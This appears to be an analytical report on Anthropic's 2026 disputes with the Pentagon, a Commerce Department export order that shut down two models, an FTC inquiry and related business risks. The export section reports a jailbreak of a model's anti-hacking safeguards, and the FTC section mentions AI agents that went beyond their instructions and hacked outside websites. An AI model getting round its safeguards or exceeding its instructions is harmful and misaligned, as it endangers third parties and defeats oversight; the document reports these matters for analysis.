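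Lin held that it had not. The two bans had been in force for two years while the Pentagon granted clearances and praised Claude, and no document mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. She also pointed to a filing in which the government argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract allowed. She read this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic from punishment. That inference seems a little hasty, since the refusal itself might have destroyed the Pentagon's trust, and a late signature might not have restored it. The memo's complaints about the press are stronger evidence.

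Lin was also struck by how the government behaved towards a company it supposedly saw as a saboteur. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked about declaring Claude essential to national security, and the day after he signed it, Michael was close to a deal with Anthropic. From April, officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

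She agreed with Anthropic on due process. She held that section 3252 is about covert acts and hacks, and that being stubborn about contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. It never explained, internally or to Congress, why a milder measure would not work. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it had used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

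Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no constitutional power to give the order, as well as some of its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry it out. Lin granted the company's request to set aside the designation and Hegseth's post and to permanently bar agencies from acting on the president's order. The ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

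### The Washington ruling

Companies challenge a section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic did worse there from the start. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a University of Michigan database of civil rights cases. Anthropic, however, had estimated that the contracts at risk were worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

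The argument on 19 May went much the same way. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of the technology. Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

The D.C. Circuit judges split the same way on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, posed a risk.

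The main legal question was whether section 4713 requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the key passages and criticizes the ruling. It was published by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." It read each verb in the definition of supply-chain risk separately and gave it a neutral dictionary meaning. To "manipulate" something is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" something is "to decline to grant or allow" it. On that reading, a supplier that controls how its product works to withhold a lawful use is a supply-chain risk, even if it is open and well-meaning.

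The text of the statute partly supports the majority. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, whereas the older law has "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. But courts also read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction.

Henderson's dissent took that approach and also drew on the law's legislative history. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. Under the majority's reading, she argued, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk, and in fact a certainty, of manipulation. This is a serious objection, because software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products. A partial reply is that the restriction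 must affect how the product works, and the Pentagon must still decide that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But that may not be much of a check when judges are as deferential as these. Frazier made a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the court had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

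The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. According to Clearinghouse, the majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 Act or the Constitution. The panel's view of what caused the designation probably made the retaliation claim difficult. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, and Katsas's opinion opens similarly. Lin had attributed the designation to what Anthropic said about the dispute.

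### How both rulings can stand

Hegseth issued two designations against Anthropic, and each court reviewed one of them. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, and the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in place. In early September, before winning in the D.C. Circuit, the government told that court that the two were "distinct agency actions" and that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic there, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

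Since one valid designation is enough, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and tell contractors to keep it out of their Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the broader measures, so civilian agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may use it in the rest of their business. The remaining legal restriction is much smaller than the one Hegseth announced in February. Customers may still avoid Claude out of caution, a commercial risk that neither court could rule out.

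The different wording of the statutes explains how "supply-chain risk" could cover Anthropic in one case and not in the other, but it explains the constitutional rulings less well. The same officials made both decisions in the same week, relying largely on the same memo, yet Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found no violation. Neither court has to follow the other. Lin's court is under the Ninth Circuit, where the government appealed her preliminary injunction in April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin, two federal appeals courts would have ruled differently on closely related facts, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to take the case. For now, Anthropic's defeat carries more legal weight than its win because it comes from an appeals court and sets a precedent for every later challenge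 under section 4713.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its decision or, failing that, asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). A majority of those judges must vote for en banc rehearing, and they usually do so only when a panel's decision conflicts with precedent or raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic argued that this decision does both.

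Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's central complaint that the majority gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that section 4713 normally requires. The panel had accepted that he could act at once on urgent national security grounds.

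Anthropic can cite a recent precedent on whether the Pentagon must give a company notice before designating it. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a "Chinese military company". As Lin described the decision nine days later, the court held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai first, because it had shown no particular need for urgency. It would be odd if a Chinese company on a military blacklist was entitled to a warning but an American company with a top-secret clearance was not. However, the two cases involve different statutes, and section 4713 has an express exception for urgent cases. Winning on this point might also help Anthropic little, because the court sent Hesai's designation back to the Pentagon without cancelling it.

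Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website on national security law, that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. It also helps Anthropic that Democratic presidents appointed most of the active judges, and that Henderson, who dissented, is a Republican appointee. But three cases in eight years is a small sample, and it leaves out the petitions for full-court review that the court turned down, as it does nearly all of them. Anthropic's chances are surely much better than those of a typical petitioner, but it may be too strong to call review likely.

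The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. If the court denies the petition, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the court grants it, the panel's judgment would normally be vacated, but the designation would stay in force until the full court ruled, unless the judges suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April.

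## How the Pentagon dispute could cost Anthropic other customers

Losing every government contract would barely affect Anthropic's finances, but losing even a small share of its other customers would have a noticeable effect, because the company has committed to costs it can't easily cut. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes cloud providers billions of dollars for computing, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

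In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in operating profit. If it had lost 5% of that revenue and its costs had stayed the same, its profit would have fallen by $840 million, or 45%. This is a worst case, because Anthropic could have sold some of the unused computing capacity to others.

In the S-1, Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's February order and the designation. It also warned of "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome, including "negative perceptions among existing and prospective customers, partners, employees, and investors". Nolan connects the second warning to the Pentagon litigation, while the Reuters story in Business Standard applies it to such government measures generally. According to Nolan, Anthropic added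 that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections. It separately warned that agencies might change their view of the company. Neither article quotes a warning specifically about defence contractors or cloud companies dropping Claude, though "customers" and "partners" could include both.

### Government sales

Anthropic's government business was small but growing fast when the dispute began. According to Judge Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company had expected several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. Its public-sector recurring revenue quadrupled between December and the end of January, and Anthropic forecast a business worth billions within five years.

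Government agencies then began to drop Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, removed Claude from its platform for providing AI tools to agencies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Anthropic it was shutting Claude down. *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a brief news summary, reports that the company cut its 2026 public-sector forecast from more than $500 million to about $350 million.

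Some of this was more an interruption than a loss. Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the president's order, and by the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. Even the original $500 million would be less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue in July. The larger loss may be the growth Anthropic expected over the next five years, which nobody can measure yet.

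### Defence contractors

In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to write the restriction on Claude into all current and future contracts with defence suppliers. Lin found it undisputed that, before her injunction, many contractors were looking to stop relying on Anthropic. Three customers that were government contractors cancelled their contracts or received government instructions to do so. Law firms advised clients to audit their exposure and arrange alternatives.

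Contractors also had trouble working out what counted as using Claude. Trade associations told the court that their members didn't know whether the Pentagon would reject products already on sale that contained code Claude had written. On 24 March the government's lawyer agreed that, under the designation before Lin, a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, even to write software for a national security system. Most contractors would have expected a much broader restriction from Hegseth's post, which had come out more than three weeks earlier.

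The effect reached companies outside defence. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The design software company Figma had used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. In May it disclosed that the designation might hurt its sales to the government, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A software company that sells to federal agencies has a reason to choose another model even if most of its customers are private, because maintaining a separate version for the government costs money.

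### Commercial customers

More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. According to Lin's March order, three deals worth over $180 million fell apart close to signing, and other customers asked for shorter or smaller contracts. Potential partners wanted the right to terminate unilaterally. A news summary describes two financial firms that would not close deals worth a combined $80 million without that right, and a client that halved a $10 million deal.

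An exit clause makes a contract less useful to Anthropic, even if it doesn't reduce revenue at signing, because Anthropic has to buy computing years ahead and needs to predict which customers will still be paying. So at least one outcome that Anthropic presented as a possibility in October, customers demanding extra protection, had already occurred by March.

The March losses are in a public court order, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden them. The losses also may not have been material, since the $180 million is about 1% of one quarter's revenue and Anthropic might have received it over several years.

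### Cloud and chip suppliers

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* pointed out. The ban would also have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which do business with the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing. Trade associations asked the court whether their members could keep hosting Claude even "for purely commercial customers with no defense connection".

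Losing a large cloud company could do the most damage, because Anthropic needs its computing capacity to serve everyone else, but this risk also has the least evidence behind it. The government's lawyer conceded in March that the ban had no legal effect. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post from June, describes Amazon investing another $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more later, while Anthropic committed over $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. In September, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* still listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's suppliers, along with SpaceX, a major military contractor. These companies would probably reconsider only if there were a new, broader order.

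### The sworn estimates

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated the losses in a sworn declaration when the company sued on 9 March. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces long extracts from the declaration. Rao's estimates depend mainly on how customers interpret the government's actions.

| Rao's assumption | Estimated effect on 2026 revenue |
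|---|---|
| Customers think the restriction covers only work for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars at risk |
| Defence contractors and others dependent on the Pentagon think any business with Anthropic endangers their contracts | A 50–100% fall in revenue from those customers |
| All customers, weighted by how likely each is to take the broad view | A fall of "multiple billions of dollars" |

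The extracts don't include the probabilities or Anthropic's revenue from defence contractors, so outsiders can't check the final figure. Rao had some reason to expect the broad interpretation, because a major investor had told him that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

Four days before the lawsuit, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. This is compatible with Rao's declaration, since Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered and Rao was estimating what worried customers might do. But neither statement is neutral, because Amodei was trying to keep customers and Rao was trying to convince a judge that the company faced irreparable harm. The government did not rebut Rao's figures. The Washington appeals judges, who described the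 financial risk as "relatively contained" in April, still thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" to its revenue and reputation, according to Bloomberg Government.

In August Lin cited the same range as the likely result if the full ban came back, but by then Anthropic was several times larger. A loss of $2 billion, about the least that "multiple billions" could mean, would be 14% of February's annualised revenue but only 3% of July's. The full ban has not come back, and the designation that survived in Washington is close to Rao's narrow assumption. The hundreds of millions are therefore a better guide to the present risk than the billions, although Rao calculated both for a much smaller company.

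Rao also described a feedback loop in which customers leave, investors withdraw and a shortage of money drives away more customers. This did not happen. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand.

### What happened to revenue

In March, Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that businesses would "put pencils down" on Anthropic projects. Some did, as the court record shows, but Anthropic's total sales grew very quickly. Annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $14 billion in February and nearly $20 billion a few weeks later, according to a CNBC report by Booth. AlgeriaTech reports that it rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, and it was reportedly about $65 billion in July.

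The number of customers rose too. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for US businesses, tracks what share of them pay for each AI company's products. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reported that Anthropic's share rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, a record monthly gain. It reached 34.4% in April, ahead of OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded of the dispute that "businesses shrugged it off."

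The March figure is good evidence that customers were not leaving Anthropic in large numbers. The government had argued in court that the company's rising valuation showed it wasn't suffering irreparable harm, and Lin answered that the valuation reflected her injunction's protection. But the injunction came on 26 March, so Ramp's customers were signing up with Anthropic for nearly four weeks while the ban was in force.

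Kharazian's conclusion still goes further than the data support. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it makes any payment during the month. A defence contractor that cut its spending on Claude from $10 million to $10,000 would still count as an adopter. Tech Jack Solutions adds that the index misses AI embedded in other software, which is how Figma's customers use Claude. The index is therefore poor at detecting the losses that most worried Rao, which would come from a fairly small number of large customers with government work.

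Fast growth could easily have hidden such losses. Suppose the dispute had cost Anthropic $2 billion of annualised revenue by July. Revenue would then have grown by 364% since February, instead of 379% without the dispute. Outsiders could not have noticed the difference, especially in a booming market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that business spending on AI had reached $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. To show that the dispute cost Anthropic nothing, an analyst would need to know how much the company would have sold without it.

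A better argument that the losses were small is that Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted Claude. The analyst in the Morningstar interview said that computing "can be a bottleneck" at Anthropic's current growth rate. A company short of capacity can give a departing customer's share to another customer and lose little revenue. Once Anthropic has enough capacity to meet demand, however, the loss of the customers who left in March will start to reduce its revenue.

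Growth did slow in the summer. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the second quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. That is $67 billion on an annualized basis, barely above the reported July rate, so if both figures are right, most of the increase had come by July. Mowshowitz blamed models weaker than OpenAI's, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and possibly the season. The Pentagon dispute is unlikely to be the main cause, because the cancellations in the court record came in March and sales boomed for months afterwards. The wider market has also cooled. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October. If that continues, Anthropic will have less new business to make up for any customers it loses.

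### Did the dispute attract customers and staff?

Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US rankings on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth's announcements. The publicity very probably helped. But Booth also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's business comes from enterprises, so a surge in free downloads is weak evidence about most of its revenue.

Anthropic's rise among businesses began well before the dispute, so Ramp's figures for March do not establish that the dispute attracted businesses too. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* puts its share at under 8% in April 2025, and by February it was winning about 70% of head-to-head contests. Its February gain was also a record. Tech Jack Solutions credits the April lead to demand for Claude Code, predictable pricing and the company's recent fundraising. Some buyers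 may have admired Anthropic's refusal, or simply heard of Claude because of it, but payment data does not show whether a company chose its supplier on principle or for its coding assistant.

There is even less evidence that the dispute has helped Anthropic attract staff. Pentagon officials suspected that Amodei's public refusal was partly aimed at engineers at rival companies, according to Axios, and 38 employees of major AI companies signed a court brief warning that the government's actions would chill debate. Signing the brief is a sign of sympathy, but it doesn't show that they would change jobs. There seem to be no published hiring figures that could be used to check for an effect, and Anthropic's S-1 listed employees among the people who might come to think worse of the company.

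## Export controls and other federal powers over Anthropic's products

The Pentagon's designation could reduce Anthropic's commercial sales only if customers decided to leave. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order with a more direct effect, and that night Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

### The June shutdown

Export controls are government rules on who may receive a technology. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them for civilian technology that also has military uses. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item abroad or to share controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). For this purpose, foreign nationals include people on work visas but not green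 card holders.

BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed letter", which requires a licence for a particular product and takes effect immediately. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Amodei on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, and which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, which can include up to 20 years in prison for individuals who wilfully break export rules.

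The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), so Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it couldn't tell which users were American. A credit card or an internet address may show a customer's location but not their citizenship, and a business that builds Claude into its own product may have thousands of users Anthropic never deals with. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

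### The argument about Fable 5's safeguards

Lutnick's letter cited powers over technology that an adversary's military intelligence service might use, but it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Mayer Brown, the order followed a warning to senior officials from a US company whose researchers had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. Without those safeguards, Fable 5 could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. This explains why officials used export controls. If the safeguards failed, a foreign intelligence service with an ordinary subscription might get abilities that the US would never license it to have.

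Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) came out the same evening. The company had seen a demonstration, and it said the flaws Fable 5 found there were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them too. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that narrower jailbreaks exist for every company's models, and that recalling a product over one of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with fair procedures and technical evidence.

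Dozens of security executives backed Anthropic in an open letter that weekend, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them, Chris Wysopal, said the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. Since the government published no evidence, the public record favours Anthropic. Anthropic's reply leaves a gap, though, because a demonstration that found minor flaws doesn't establish the most a skilled attacker could have done. Semafor observed that defending Fable 5 as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws risked giving up the moral high ground. That defence also weakened Anthropic's commercial pitch, which is that it is the careful AI company.

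### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained offline. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

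On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the trade-law term for a technology reaching someone who should not have it. By then Anthropic had added a new safety filter and, according to DW, agreed to look for security problems proactively and deal with them. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

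Bove reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal testers early access to later models, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### Why this differs from the Pentagon dispute

Hegseth had given Anthropic a choice and a deadline, and his designation left most of its customers free to keep using Claude. Lutnick's order gave no such choice, and every customer lost both models at once. Anthropic had no contract with the Commerce Department to sign or refuse, and giving up all its government work would not have protected it. The order ended when BIS changed its assessment of the risk, without a contract or a court ruling. But Bove, citing Politico, reports that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted, so there was some room for negotiation.

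The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had restricted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on servers it controls and lets customers send questions over the internet. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict people from every foreign country.

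At least one customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. But the law that authorises export controls exempts them from most ordinary court review of agency decisions, so a challenger usually has to show that BIS went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Even in a strong case, the ruling might come too late to help. Anthropic waited 17 days for Judge Lin's injunction in March, which is fast for a federal court. If it had sued over the export order on the day it arrived and won at the same speed, it would have got Fable 5 back two days sooner than it did.

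### What a second shutdown could cost

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that similar actions could happen in the future, according to Business Standard. In June, David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that the two sides would soon make up, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". It had not happened again by late October, when Stanciuc reported that the S-1 still listed the return of export controls as a risk.

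The June shutdown is a poor guide to what export controls could cost Anthropic. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that customers had Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to come to depend on it, and that the available revenue figures are too far apart to isolate the effect of nineteen days without it. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the shutdown hardly changed its central forecast for the listing but made very bad outcomes more likely, and that most of this reversed when Lutnick lifted the controls.

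A shutdown of a model that businesses had used for months would do more damage. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $183 million a day. If the government stopped a model that earned, for illustration, 30% of that, again for nineteen days, Anthropic would lose about $1 billion in sales, more than half of the quarter's adjusted operating profit. Some customers would switch to an older Claude model during the shutdown, which would reduce the loss, but others would switch to a competitor and might not return.

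Anthropic can limit the damage by checking its users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. With reliable checks, Anthropic could respond to the next order by cutting off only foreign users. It would still lose their business, and American customers would have to prove their citizenship.

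BIS could also act less abruptly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which models concern the government. Congress or the White House might instead restrict particular countries. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of future rules that could stop it serving customers linked to China or make it add technical barriers to access. Such rules would permanently cost Anthropic some sales, but they would be much less likely to take a product away from US customers.

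### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun in the summer. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) noted that the confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House.

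The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The FTC has not said publicly which conduct it is examining, but Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) describes, as background, several cases in which companies' AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. Those cases may not fit the definition of unfairness well, because the harm fell on other organisations rather than on people using Claude. Deception might be easier to argue against Anthropic, because the FTC could compare the company's many public statements about the safety of its models with what the models did.

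So far the FTC appears to be gathering information. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the FTC was preparing to request documents and executives' testimony. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), it also planned to ask METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for information.

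Answering such requests mostly means paying lawyers and using management time. A large fine from a first investigation is unlikely, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need more than eight months of adjusted operating profit to cover a fine that size.

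An FTC order can also restrict a product. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. A comparable order against Anthropic might require outside audits or limit what its agents may do without a person's approval. Limits on agents would hurt more than audits, since businesses pay for agents largely so that people don't have to supervise every step. The FTC would normally take months or years to reach that stage, so Anthropic would have more warning than the 5:21 p.m. letter gave it, and it could contest the order in court.

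### The White House framework for new models

Ten days before the export order, the president signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government over new models. A developer can show a model to federal officials before release, and the officials can test it and raise concerns. The executive order does not give them the power to block the release.

Participation may feel less voluntary after June. On the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, another AI developer said it had shown its next models to the government and would release them first to a small group of partners, as the government had asked. Mayer Brown reports that the company called this a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. The government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, so refusing would have been risky.

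The main harm to Anthropic is delay. AI models are outdated within months, and Mowshowitz had blamed the company's slower summer growth partly on its models being weaker than OpenAI's. If Anthropic had to hold back a new model for six weeks, it would lose a good part of the time in which that model was the best available. The loss would be smaller if competitors faced the same wait.

Anthropic could also benefit from the cooperation. Bove quotes its hope that this would lead to "systematic rules for the whole industry", and a company that knows the test in advance can plan for it. But the government had taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Lutnick still issued his order three days after the launch. Unless the framework includes some assurance that a model that passes can stay on sale, Anthropic could accept the delay and still face a shutdown.

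### Antitrust and the large suppliers

Anthropic told investors that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, but they also sell their own AI models. Broadcom designs AI chips.

Press reports identified Amazon as the company that took the Fable 5 jailbreak to the White House, according to Roytburg, though some reports said Amazon had gone to Anthropic first. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, but it also sells competing models through Bedrock, its service for businesses that want to rent AI. Amazon may have been worried by what its researchers found, but it is also one of the few investors that could gain customers when Anthropic loses them.

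Under the Clayton Act of 1914, the Justice Department and the FTC can challenge a purchase of shares that may substantially reduce competition, even years afterwards. Both agencies have looked at Anthropic's investors. In January 2024 the FTC demanded information about the AI partnerships of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its staff published a report a year later that raised concerns about the cloud companies' influence over AI developers but accused nobody of breaking the law. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the judge in its case over Google's search monopoly to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would help OpenAI and Microsoft, and the department dropped the request in March 2025.

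According to the S-1, Anthropic's business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. This makes it harder to argue that Amazon or Google controls the company, but the government could still object to an exclusive supply agreement or to a partner's access to sensitive information.

The cost to shareholders would depend on the remedy. If a court made Google sell its stake, a very large block of shares would come onto the market and might push the price down for a while, but Anthropic's revenue would not change. A ban on exclusive terms might help Anthropic by letting it buy computing elsewhere. Shareholders would lose more if the dispute led a supplier to invest less or build fewer data centres for Anthropic, because the company needs so much computing.

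### Nationalisation

Nolan's account of the S-1 also lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks, along with the Pentagon dispute. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the filing may omit one version of this risk, in which the government takes control of Anthropic without paying for most of the company. Both accounts could be correct if Anthropic warned about nationalization only in general terms.

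The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, would be a poor tool for nationalising Anthropic. The president can use it to place compulsory orders, but it is unclear whether such an order could oblige Anthropic to train a version of Claude it doesn't sell. Even if so, shareholders would still own the company and the government would have to pay for what it ordered. The Act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

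Under a 1948 military draft law, if a company refuses a compulsory defence order, the president may take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it in return for fair payment. Congress wrote the law with factories in mind. Taking over Anthropic's premises would achieve little, because the company rents much of its computing from other companies and its most valuable assets are the model weights and the people who know how to improve them.

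A president has little power to seize a company without a law authorizing it. Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he needed authority from Congress. Even if Congress grants that authority, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means market value. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when Porcaro was writing in November.

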